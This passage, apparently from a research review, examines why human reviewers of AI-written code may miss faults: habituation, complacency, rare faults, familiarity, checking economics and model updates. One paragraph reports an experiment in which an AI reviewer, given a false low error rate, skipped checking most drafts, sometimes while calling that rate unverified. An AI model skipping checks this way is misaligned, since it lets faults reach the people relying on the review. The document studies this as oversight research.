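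Attention partly recovered with rest. Within a day, people made about a quarter of a fixation fewer with each showing, a drop of about three quarters of a fixation from the first showing to the fourth. By the next day's session, they had regained 0.37 of a fixation, roughly half of that drop. The scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

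The same team then tested behavior in a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked apps from an online store they believed was unrelated to the researchers. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had been told to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on the list. They saw only about five warnings a day. They rejected 87 percent of the dangerous apps at the start and 64 percent by the end, even though they had a night's rest between sessions and weekends off.

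Among the 55 students whose warning always looked the same, the rejection rate fell from 87 to 55 percent. Among the other 47, whose warning kept changing its appearance, it fell only to 76 percent. Students in either group might reasonably have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated, because the researchers had made sure that the apps were safe and nothing bad ever happened to anyone's phone. Since both groups had the same grounds for concluding this, the 21-point gap between them has to come from how the warnings looked. That leaves a fall of about 11 points for everything else, including any such conclusion.

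These numbers probably don't carry over to code review. A warning is nearly the same every time, as is a request to run a routine command, but each pull request contains something new to read. Reviewers could habituate only to what a model's outputs share, such as the layout of the summary or the tidy style of the code. Vance and colleagues also analysed only the dangerous apps, so we can't tell from their result whether the students noticed less or had become more willing to accept apps. If habituation is the problem, a rest should partly help, and so should varying how the work looks. A new reviewer would bring fresh attention, but perhaps not for long, because the decline begins early.

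### Watching the thing that looks after itself

Automation complacency depends on what else a person has to do. Someone with several tasks tends to shift their limited attention away from whichever task seems to be running smoothly. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

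The classic experiment is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. People caught about 33 percent of the malfunctions the system missed when reliability was constant and 82 percent when it varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were their only task, people caught nearly everything, however reliable the system was.

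Reviewing a coding model that is nearly always right resembles the constant condition, and an engineer who does it between other jobs resembles the participants with three tasks. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues also fit the pattern, as they were much better at catching a hidden defect just after the agent had visibly failed. The parallel is limited because a gauge needs constant watching, while a reviewer who opens a pull request is already paying attention to it. Her complacency would therefore show mainly in how soon she ends the review.

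The effect develops within minutes and occurs in experts too, so replacing the reviewer should help little. Giving her fewer competing tasks should help more. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes another established remedy, returning control to the operator from time to time. In software, reviewers of AI code might still write some code themselves.

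### Faults that hardly ever appear

People also miss things more often when they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images somewhat like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found a similar result with pictures of tools hidden among toys, fruit and other objects. The table gives the averages for ten of their participants, along with *d'* and *c* calculated from those averages with the formulas given earlier.

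| Displays with a target | Targets missed | False alarms | *d'* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

As targets became rarer, misses tripled. People's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets, barely changed, but they needed stronger evidence before they reported a target. These estimates are rough because each false alarm rate is based on fewer than ten false alarms.

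The rule for the best threshold justifies some of this relaxation. The odds against a target rise from 1:1 in the top row to 49:1 in the bottom row, so with fixed stakes the threshold β should rise 49-fold. The participants' β, which is *e* raised to the power (*d'* × *c*), rose about 19-fold. They missed many more targets, but they relaxed less than the rule would justify if the stakes were unchanged.

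Many of their misses were also mistaken key presses. Another ten participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 10 percent of the rarest targets. They had often noticed the target just after answering "absent". Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity would matter much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image rather than under three.

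Evidence from a hospital suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes how he and his colleagues slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening service, one or two a week over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When a group of radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12 percent. Rarity may not account for the whole gap, because people reading a special batch of cases probably know they are being tested.

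Boredom may be part of the mechanism. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in missed targets when targets were rare. But it can't easily explain search speed, because people whose minds had wandered took longer over displays without a target, whereas rarity made people quicker.

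Unlike the other explanations, rarity has little to do with exposure. Faults are as rare for a fresh reviewer as for an immersed one, so replacing reviewers won't make them more common. At most, a reviewer needs some exposure to learn how rare faults are, so she may search harder over her first few dozen outputs and then settle into the same habits as her colleagues.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect by making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at, or filming them as they searched. Warning people does not seem to be enough either: Fleck and Mitroff told their participants that targets would be very rare and urged them not to answer "absent" automatically.

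Planted targets work better. Becker and colleagues gave 102 students 250 displays, of which 10 percent contained a target. Students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block where half had a target or scattered through the task with a target in each. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. Bursts of frequent targets had also helped in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, but false alarms rose in that case, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Airport screeners also improved during a run of frequent threats, and the improvement carried over when threats became rare again, according to Hopkin in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

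The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. This limit is serious because people miss the rarest kinds of target most. In a baggage-screening game described in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science), players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer may likewise catch a bug that a model produces every week but miss one it produces once a year, and planting more of the weekly bug won't help her find the yearly one.

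*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Rarity can also make people flag too much. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the tendency to miss rare cases with a tendency to stretch a category as clear examples of it become rarer, and examines whether feedback determines which occurs. A reviewer who stretched her idea of a fault would start flagging trivial things as the model improved.

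### Text the reader already knows

Writers often overlook their own typing errors. One explanation is that a reader who knows what comes next can fill in the words from memory without looking closely at the page. But familiarity could also help a reader catch errors, because someone who already understands a text has more attention left for checking it.

Having written a text seems to make people worse at finding its errors, but having read it before can help. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) found that students who proofread essays were worse at detecting errors in their own than in other people's. In *Proofreading Familiar Text*, Levy (1983) found that people detected errors better in passages they had read beforehand.

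Someone who has reviewed one model for months didn't write its outputs, and most of them are new to her even if the style is not. The proofreading results apply less directly to her than to two narrower cases. An engineer who gave an agent detailed instructions is partly an author, and she may see what she asked for instead of what the agent wrote. A reviewer on the third round of the same pull request is rereading. Judging by Levy's evidence, that might make her better at finding the remaining faults. Bringing in a new reader therefore makes sense in the engineer's case but could be a waste in the rereader's.

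### When checking less is the sensible choice

A reviewer may also check less because she has worked out, correctly or not, that checking isn't worth the time. A check pays when

$$\text{probability of a fault} \times \text{loss if it gets through} > \text{cost of the check}$$

This assumes that the check would find the fault. If it would find only some faults, the left side shrinks in proportion.

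*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a draft with nine figures, each of which takes three minutes to check. If a wrong figure reaches the client, ten hours are lost. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5 percent. Skipping the check loses an average of an hour when that chance is 10 percent but only 12 minutes when it is 2 percent, so in the second case the reviewer does better to skip it.

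Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should look when she can stop at any point. Suppose that finding a fault takes κ minutes on average if there is one, that a missed fault costs *c* minutes later (not the *c* that measures strictness), and that a fault found in time costs *R* minutes to repair. If the share of faulty drafts is *q*, the best checking time is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

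No checking is worthwhile when the model's error rate is below *q*†. If the error rate is higher, a reviewer who follows the formula lets through faults in a share *q*† of all drafts, no matter how far the error rate is above *q*†.

Lijo's illustrative values are five minutes to find a fault, ten to repair it and 600 lost if it is missed, which makes *q*† about 0.85 percent. If 10 percent of drafts are faulty, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each, and she will catch about 92 percent of the faults. If the model improves until 1 percent are faulty, she should spend less than a minute on each and will catch only about 15 percent of the faults, but clients will receive no more faulty drafts than before.

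The reasoning fails when the reviewer has the error rate wrong. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts of company figures, 30 percent of which contained an error, and its prompt included the time values from the example. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no errors got through. When it gave the rate as 3 percent, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5 percent of the drafts. The misinformed reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3 percent rate unverified but still checked nothing.

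Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so they missed it only when they didn't look up such a line. If people behave similarly, the remedy is a better estimate of the error rate, but ruling out a rate above 4.5 percent with 95 percent confidence requires about 67 fully checked drafts with no faults.

Whether people behave similarly is less clear. A model that responds to stakes stated in its prompt is partly following instructions. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal. This suggests that stakes matter to people, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward. Wolfe thinks people have little voluntary control over how they search for rare things.

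### The attitudes reviewers start with

All of these explanations concern what happens during the work. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) suggests that people's prior beliefs may matter more. In this experiment, 2,784 participants checked values that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, and accepted or flagged each one. Some had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier.

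Those attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong values. The experimenters also made the AI's suggestions in the first three tables either all correct or all faulty, but neither this nor offering a bonus for accuracy meaningfully changed how people performed.

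These results don't fit well with the idea that reviewers keep adjusting their effort to the evidence and the stakes, which predicts that a run of early errors or a bonus would make people more careful. One finding does fit the idea that people check less when it takes more effort. When people who flagged a value also had to type in the right one, they flagged less and let more errors through. The experiment is evidence against lasting first impressions, but it covered only three tables, so we can't infer much from it about how someone reviews their four-hundredth output.

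If the reviewers who stay are the ones who like AI, they may have missed more errors from the start, which adds to the earlier worry about comparing experienced reviewers with newcomers.

The table shows which remedies each explanation favours. Where nobody has tested a remedy directly, the entry is a judgement based on the mechanism.

| Explanation | A rest | A new reviewer | Planted faults | Better information about error rates |
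| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | Helps in part | Helps for a while | May help by breaking the monotony | Little effect |
| Automation complacency | Little effect | Little effect | Should help by making failures visible | Unclear |
| Rare faults | May help if minds are wandering | No cure, because faults stay as rare | Help if they resemble the real ones | Little effect |
| Familiar text | May help if the reader forgets the wording | Helps with an author's own text | Little effect | No effect |
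| Rational economy | No effect | Helps only if she knows the error rate better | Help by revealing how much reviewers miss | The main remedy |

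## Does knowing the material or the model help a reviewer find faults?

Replacing an immersed reviewer brings in fresh attention but loses what she has learned about the code and the model. Studies of software teams suggest that knowing the material helps a good deal, although most of them measure something other than faults caught. There is much less evidence on whether knowing the model helps, and an update can make that knowledge misleading.

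### Reviewers who had seen the file before

In the largest study, *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, from Microsoft, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) studied what makes a review comment useful to the developer who wrote the code. They first interviewed seven developers, who rated 145 comments on their own recent changes. The developers valued comments that pointed out bugs, untested cases or a better tool, and most also saw some use in small points about naming and layout. They had little use for praise, false alarms, or questions asked only to understand the code.

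The researchers then labelled another 844 comments by hand and trained a classifier on the combined set. It relied mainly on whether the author later changed the code within one line of the comment, but also used how people had marked the discussion, such as "resolved" or "won't fix". In a test on labelled comments held back from training, 89 percent of the comments it classified as useful were useful, and it found 85 percent of the useful ones. It misclassified about 17 percent of the comments overall.

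As a further check, five developers rated 125 comments on their own changes. The classifier labelled as useful 91 of the 97 comments they called useful, but also half of the other 28. If such mistakes are equally common for all reviewers, the measured differences between reviewers are smaller than the real ones.

Bosu and colleagues ran the classifier on 1,496,340 comments from 190,050 reviews in five projects, and it labelled 65.5 percent of them useful. The share was 32 to 37 percent for people reviewing a file for the first time and 65 to 71 percent for people who had reviewed the file before. The share kept rising until about the fifth earlier review, then levelled off at 70 to 80 percent.

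Other kinds of experience made less difference. The table gives the percentage of useful comments in each project.

| Project | Never changed the file | Had changed the file | New hires | After a year at Microsoft | Same team as the author | Another team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure | 66 | 74 | 60 | 66 | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| Bing | 60 | 71 | 62 | 67 | 67.8 | 68.6 |
| Visual Studio | 66 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
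| Office | 67 | 72 | 60 | 68 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| Exchange | 62 | 63 | no steady trend | no steady trend | 62.5 | 63.7 |

People who had changed a file ten times wrote no more useful comments than people who had changed it once. Bosu and colleagues think having reviewed a file matters more than having changed it because many teams have new developers review code before letting them change it, so a developer's first change to a file is rarely her first look at it. New hires improved most during their first nine months and little after the first year.

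So the gains from knowing the material seem to come early. Five reviews of a file is far fewer than the hundreds of outputs an immersed reviewer has read from one model. A reviewer who moved to an unfamiliar part of the code would write worse comments at first, but might catch up within weeks if she saw the same files often.

The study's closest test of familiarity with the producer compares reviewers from the author's own team with reviewers from other teams. Reviewers from other teams did slightly better in all five projects, but the gap was under 1.5 points everywhere except Visual Studio, and the researchers treat this as no real difference. Bosu and colleagues had expected teammates to do better because they know the author's abilities and care more about the team's code. The result is weak evidence either way, because an author may invite an outsider only when that person knows the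 code, which could hide a small advantage of knowing the author.

Comments also became less useful as the number of files in a change grew, perhaps because people skim large changes. If a team gives its largest changes to its most experienced reviewers, those reviewers' comments will look less useful than they would on smaller changes.

### What the measure leaves out

Most comments that code authors find useful aren't about bugs. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that only about 15 percent of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about maintainability (how easy the code will be to work with later). Even if code authors found every comment about a defect useful, these would make up less than a quarter of the useful comments. A reviewer who learns the team's conventions could therefore become far more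 useful without finding any more bugs.

Czerwonka and colleagues describe the same learning curve. People new to a part of the code made useful comments 33 percent of the time, rising to about 67 percent by their third review of it. This probably isn't independent confirmation, since the two papers share an author and both use Microsoft's review data. Czerwonka and colleagues add that comments become noticeably less useful only when a change includes about 20 files or more.

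A bigger problem is that missed faults produce no comments, so the share of useful comments doesn't count them. That share is like the share of a reviewer's flags that are right, which she can raise just by flagging less. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity *d'* of 1.81 checks the 1,000 outputs from the earlier example, 100 of which are faulty. If she is very strict, she might flag 80 of the faulty outputs and 147 sound ones, so 35 percent of her flags are right. If she relaxes until she flags only 39 faulty outputs and 17 sound ones, 70 percent are right. That matches the improvement Microsoft's reviewers showed with experience, but she catches about half as many faults.

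This probably isn't what happened at Microsoft. The improvement came within a few reviews of a file, before people had much time to grow lax. A simpler explanation is that people who don't know a file misread it and ask questions about it. But those questions also make newcomers look worse at finding faults than they are. A newcomer who asks three questions and finds one bug scores 25 percent, while a veteran who finds the same bug and asks nothing scores 100 percent. Bosu and colleagues also compared different groups of people, and those who review a file repeatedly are often the ones their coworkers already trust with it.

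The measure would probably work even less well for AI-written code. A human author can reject a mistaken suggestion, but a coding agent may carry it out, and the classifier would then probably count the suggestion as useful.

### Reviewers without expertise, and later defects

Defects found after release are more direct evidence of the faults reviewers miss. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) compared these defects with the experience of the people who had worked on the code. They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and four of OpenStack, which runs cloud computing services. They treated each directory of code as a module and kept only modules in which every change had been reviewed.

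For each person who had contributed to a module in the six months before a release, the researchers calculated what share of the changes the person had written and what share of the reviewing the person had done. If several people had reviewed one change, the researchers split the credit among them. Anyone with 5 percent or less of both counted as lacking expertise in the module. The researchers then searched the two months after the release for changes that fixed defects.

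Counting reviews greatly changed who looked like an expert. Between 67 and 86 percent of a module's contributors had reviewed its changes but written none. Of the people who had written few or no changes, 13 to 58 percent had done more than 5 percent of the reviewing.

Modules with later defects had a larger share of people who lacked expertise. Thongtanunam (2016) measures this gap with Cliff's delta in *Studying Reviewer Selection and Involvement in Modern Code Review Processes*, the thesis that contains the full analysis. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen defective module has a larger share of such people than a randomly chosen clean one, minus the chance that it has a smaller share. The values ranged from 0.44 to 0.71, so, ignoring ties, the defective module had the larger share in 72 to 85 percent of pairs.

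Modules that are larger or change more tend to have more defects, so the researchers controlled for module size, the amount of code changed and how widely the changes were spread. The share of contributors without expertise still helped explain which modules had defects in five of the six releases. In four releases, the likelihood of defects rose steeply once more than half of the contributors lacked expertise. Modules with many contributors who wrote little but reviewed a lot tended to have fewer defects, which suggests that reviewing experience matters even for people who seldom write the code.

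This is better evidence than useful comments, but the definition of expertise has a flaw. The shares of reviewing in a module add up to 100 percent, so at most 19 people can each have more than 5 percent. OpenStack modules had 17 to 32 contributors on average. If 32 people divided the reviewing equally, each would have about 3 percent and fall below the reviewing threshold, even after reviewing dozens of changes. The measure therefore partly reflects how many people work on a module, and modules with more contributors could have more defects for other reasons, such as poor coordination. The models can't separate the two because the researchers dropped the number of contributors, which overlapped too closely with the share lacking expertise.

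The models also leave out a module's earlier defects. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues included them in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), which repeated a related study on Qt and extended it to Google's Chrome browser. Earlier defects, the size of the module and who had written the code had the strongest links to later defects. The links with review measures, including two measures of reviewers' expertise, changed from release to release and depended on which other variables were in the model. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better.

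Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how the variables depended on one another and found no direct path from review to later defects. This is a reason to be cautious about the strong link in Thongtanunam's data, though poor review in the past may have caused some of the earlier defects, in which case adjusting for them would hide part of a real effect. Results from other projects are also mixed. A study of code reviews at OpenDev found no significant effect of experience with a file, while Mozilla's data link reviewers' experience to the quality of review.

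Knowing the material probably helps a reviewer find faults, but nobody has shown how many more. Data from Microsoft, Qt and OpenStack show no sign that knowing the code makes people worse at reviewing it.

### Learning where a model goes wrong

Familiarity with the model is harder to study because people usually learn about the material at the same time. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, avoided this problem by using a game. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They could accept the advice, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer, which left them with no gain or loss.

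The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so nobody could get better at spotting defects. But the AI's errors followed a rule. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. Someone who accepted all the advice would break even on average, because 80 gains of 4 cents cancel out 20 losses of 16 cents. People could come out ahead only by learning when the AI went wrong.

The workers learned this, and their earnings rose and then levelled off. So familiarity with a producer can help even when people know nothing more about the material. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the workers found out after every choice whether they had been right. They also learned simple rules more easily than complicated ones. Someone reviewing a coding model's output may never hear about the faults she missed, and the model's errors are unlikely to follow a rule as simple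 as "blue squares".

### Recognising a model's writing

People who use language models a lot do learn something about them without feedback. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether articles were written by a person or an AI. The human-written articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote a counterpart to each one with the same title and about the same length. Nobody told the freelancers which of their answers were wrong.

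Four of the nine rarely or never used language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, they identified 57 percent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 percent of the human ones as AI, which is hardly better than guessing. The five frequent users identified 93 percent of the AI articles and mislabelled only 3 percent of the human ones. Sensitivity (*d'*) was about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the frequent users. The first group was nearly as confident, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

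The frequent users then judged four more sets of 60 articles, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or had told the model to disguise. Across all five sets, their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. They mentioned word choice in 53 percent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 percent, and one noticed that the models often named people Emily or Sarah.

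Not all of this can be put down to using the models. The first frequent user edited AI-generated text every day, and the researchers then looked for four more people with similar backgrounds. Such people may also read more closely than most. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that ordinary readers do badly at the task. They gave AI-written and human-written news almost identical scores for how likely a machine was to have written it. Participants who knew more about the field were more accurate.

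More importantly, recognising a model's style is a different skill from finding its errors. Style runs through the whole text, so a reader has many chances to notice it and needs no outside knowledge to do so. An error may be one wrong number in a paragraph that is otherwise identical to the correct version, and the reader may have to look the number up to catch it. Russell and colleagues didn't test whether their freelancers could spot factual errors, partly because people had rarely used factual accuracy as a clue.

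There is some evidence that a reviewer could get worse at noticing what is wrong with a model's work while still recognising that work as well as ever. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people to judge whether pieces of news were machine-written and whether they were true. Accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71 percent over people's first ten judgements to 61 percent over their 21st to 30th, while accuracy at spotting AI-written text stayed at about 56 percent. Participants made fewer than five judgements each on average, so the later figures come from the few who kept going, and Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory.

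Recognising a model's style could even make a reviewer miss more faults, because she may feel that she has understood an output when she has only identified its source. But she may also notice when an output departs from the model's usual style and look more closely. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

### When the model changes

A code base usually changes gradually, but a new version of a model can suddenly make people's knowledge of it out of date. This happened to one of the freelancers in Russell and colleagues' study. OpenAI released o1-pro during the experiments, and the researchers used it for the last two sets of articles. The freelancer had identified between 87 and 100 percent of the AI articles in the first three sets, but identified only 17 percent of those written by o1-pro, and none when the researchers told the model to disguise its writing. The freelancer had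 taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used them too.

The other four still identified at least 90 percent of the undisguised o1-pro articles. Most of their knowledge also carried over to a different company's model. Three people who had never used Claude identified at least 97 percent of its articles, although a fourth identified only 80 percent and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human-written ones. So the knowledge doesn't always become outdated, but the people whose knowledge did had no feedback from which to learn that.

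Knowing where an AI makes errors can hurt a reviewer after the AI is updated. In the game that Bansal and colleagues ran, they replaced the AI after 75 of the 150 objects with one that was right 85 percent of the time. People earned more than they would have without the update when the new AI made errors only where the old one had, but they earned less when it made errors in new places, even though the AI had improved.

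An example with the experiment's payoffs shows why. Suppose a player has learned to distrust the 20 objects in every 100 that the old AI gets wrong. She accepts the other 80 and earns 4 cents on each, or 320 cents. The new AI gets only 15 wrong, but suppose all 15 are among the 80 she still accepts. She now earns 4 cents on each of 65 objects and loses 16 cents on each of 15, for a total of 20 cents. A newcomer who accepted everything would earn 100 cents. In the experiment, people's earnings recovered as they learned the new pattern, but they again found out after every choice whether they had been right.

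Real updates bring new errors, and a model with a better average score can still fail at problems its predecessor solved. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open-weight models on tasks that included HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Depending on the pair, they analysed 43 to 125 problems that the older version had solved, and the newer version failed 10 to 17 of these. The models were small and had only one attempt at each problem, so we shouldn't expect the same rates from the large models that companies use today.

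The model behaviors that a reviewer learns from experience may be especially likely to change. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how well GPT-4o and Llama 3 met various requirements before and after updates. Performance got worse in 22.9 percent of cases and otherwise stayed the same or improved. Drops of more than 20 percent were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. For example, between two versions released a few months apart, GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this. A reviewer who relied on that behavior would have had no instruction to check the answers against.

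People seem to adjust when they know they are using a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By the end of their time with GPT-3.5, they were phrasing their requests in much the same way from one session to the next. With GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as beginners' phrasing does. This suggests that people don't simply carry their old habits over, but the finding is about what they typed, not how carefully they checked the answers.

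But users don't always know when a chatbot has changed. In September 2026, Mistral moved its chatbot to a new system, which appeared to users mainly as a renamed option. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) was already tracking the chatbot's daily answers to the same questions. After the switch, the chatbot's comments became three to four times longer, its stated confidence fell, and its scores moved much closer to those of four other chatbots.

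*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users who can't tell what an update has changed take longer to correct their expectations, and that some may defer to the new version because they assume it is better. That assumption is often right on average, which makes it harder for a reviewer to notice the kinds of work where the new version has become less reliable.

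## Do reviewers who return to the same producer find fewer faults?

Few people have reviewed one version of an AI model for years, because developers replace models too quickly. Restaurants, factories and companies last longer, and inspectors and auditors keep going back to them. Their records show what they reported on each visit and sometimes what went wrong afterwards. In most of these records, inspectors and auditors report fewer faults when they return to a producer they know. The size of the drop varies a lot, and the producer may cause part of the drop.

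An inspector who returns to a site becomes familiar with both the producer and the material under review. By her fourth visit to a restaurant, she knows the owner and where the drains are. Changing the inspector therefore means losing both kinds of familiarity.

### Programmers who often review each other

In code review between people, researchers can separate how often two people have worked together from how well the reviewer knows the file. Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers*, did this for Nova, a large project in the open-source community OpenDev, formerly OpenStack. They drew 2,500 review comments at random from about 300,000, sorted them by hand into 18 categories, and judged whether each comment was useful, mainly by whether the code's author accepted the point.

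They then scored each comment, giving zero to any that the author rejected or ignored. Each useful comment got the average rating, on a five-point scale, that OpenDev developers had given to sample comments in the same category. These averages ranged from 2.7 for comments about spacing and layout to 4.5 for comments about missing or incorrect input checks.

A regression estimated how the score changed with each of 15 factors while the others stayed the same. Comments were very slightly less useful when the reviewer and the author had done more reviews together (coefficient −0.040, *p* = 0.03). Turzo and Bosu used the base-10 logarithm of the number of shared reviews, so the coefficient is the change in score for a tenfold increase. A pair with 100 shared reviews would score 0.08 points lower than a pair with one, which is less than a tenth of the difference between a typical useful comment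 about documentation and one about input checks.

In their second analysis, they looked at what the comments were about. Fewer than one in five pointed out a functional defect, where the code did the wrong thing. With each tenfold increase in shared reviews, the odds of a discussion comment instead of a functional one rose by 11 percent (an odds ratio of 1.11). The odds ratio was 1.09 for documentation comments and 1.13 for false alarms. It was 0.96 for suggestions to restructure the code, but that difference from 1 could easily be due to chance. So if a reviewer who hardly knows the author writes three documentation comments for every functional one, a reviewer with 100 shared reviews would write about 3.6.

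Turzo and Bosu suggest that reviewers who know an author's strengths stop checking those areas, and they recommend rotating reviewers. I don't put much weight on this.

The 15 factors together explain only 2.6 percent of the variation in usefulness (an *R*² of 0.026). A coefficient can still be correct when *R*² is low, and the researchers point out that most comments concern small matters that anyone might raise. But a team that chose its reviewers by this result would hardly notice a difference. Testing 15 factors that have no effect would turn up at least one apparent link about half the time, and the link with shared reviews is not statistically significant after the usual correction for testing many factors.

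The result may also have more to do with the code's authors than with its reviewers. Someone who has worked with the same reviewer 100 times has probably written a lot of code and makes fewer functional mistakes. None of the 15 factors measures the author's skill, so regular partners may report fewer defects because there are fewer to find. Some pairs also review each other's code, and people may go easy on a colleague who will soon review theirs, a motive that doesn't apply to a coding model. In Microsoft's data, reviewers from the author's own team did about as well as outsiders, which gives no reason to expect a large effect either.

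### Restaurant inspectors in Florida

The evidence from restaurants is much stronger. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 unannounced inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors used a 55-item checklist. The same inspector typically visited a restaurant three or four times, about six months apart, before a new inspector took over.

New inspectors reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27 percent more than returning inspectors, who reported 7.38. The table breaks this down by type of violation. Its last column compares a new inspector's first visit with the previous inspector's second visit, after adjusting for differences between restaurants, inspectors and dates.

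| Type of violation | Returning inspector | New inspector | Gap in the raw data | Gap after controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 1.47 | 2.01 | 37% | 17.5% |
| Risk factor | 2.36 | 3.05 | 29% | 14.6% |
| Non-critical | 3.54 | 4.31 | 22% | 12.7% |

Nearly all of the drop in reported violations comes at an inspector's first return visit. In one set of estimates, reported critical violations fall by about 18 percent of the average between an inspector's first and second visits, but by less than 1 percent between the second and third. With the fuller controls, each further visit lowers the count by only 0.7 to 1.8 percent. The count jumps again when a new inspector arrives.

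Jin and Lee's explanation is that an inspector new to a restaurant looks everywhere because she doesn't know where its problems are. When she returns, she concentrates on the places where she found problems before. This may be a sensible use of her time, but she can miss new problems elsewhere.

If AI review followed the same pattern, most of the drop in faults found would come early, and a reviewer who had read 400 outputs would find only slightly fewer faults than one who had read 40. The comparison is loose because the inspector returns to the same kitchen, while each pull request from a model is new work.

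### Did the newcomers look harder, or just look for other things?

Inspectors differ widely in what they report, so a returning inspector could find fewer faults than a new one without having become less attentive. Suppose a restaurant learns that its inspector cares about clean bathrooms and ignores food temperatures, so it scrubs the bathrooms and neglects the fridge. If the next inspector cares about temperatures, she will find many faults even though she looks no harder than her predecessor did.

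To separate the two explanations, Jin and Lee used the fact that each inspector visits a couple of hundred restaurants a year. Her record across all of them shows how readily she reports each type of violation, which we can call her standard, *s*. In simplified form, their model is

$$\log(\text{expected violations}) = s_{\text{current}} + \beta_{\text{new}} N + \beta_{\text{gap}}\,(s_{\text{current}} - s_{\text{previous}}) + \text{other factors}$$

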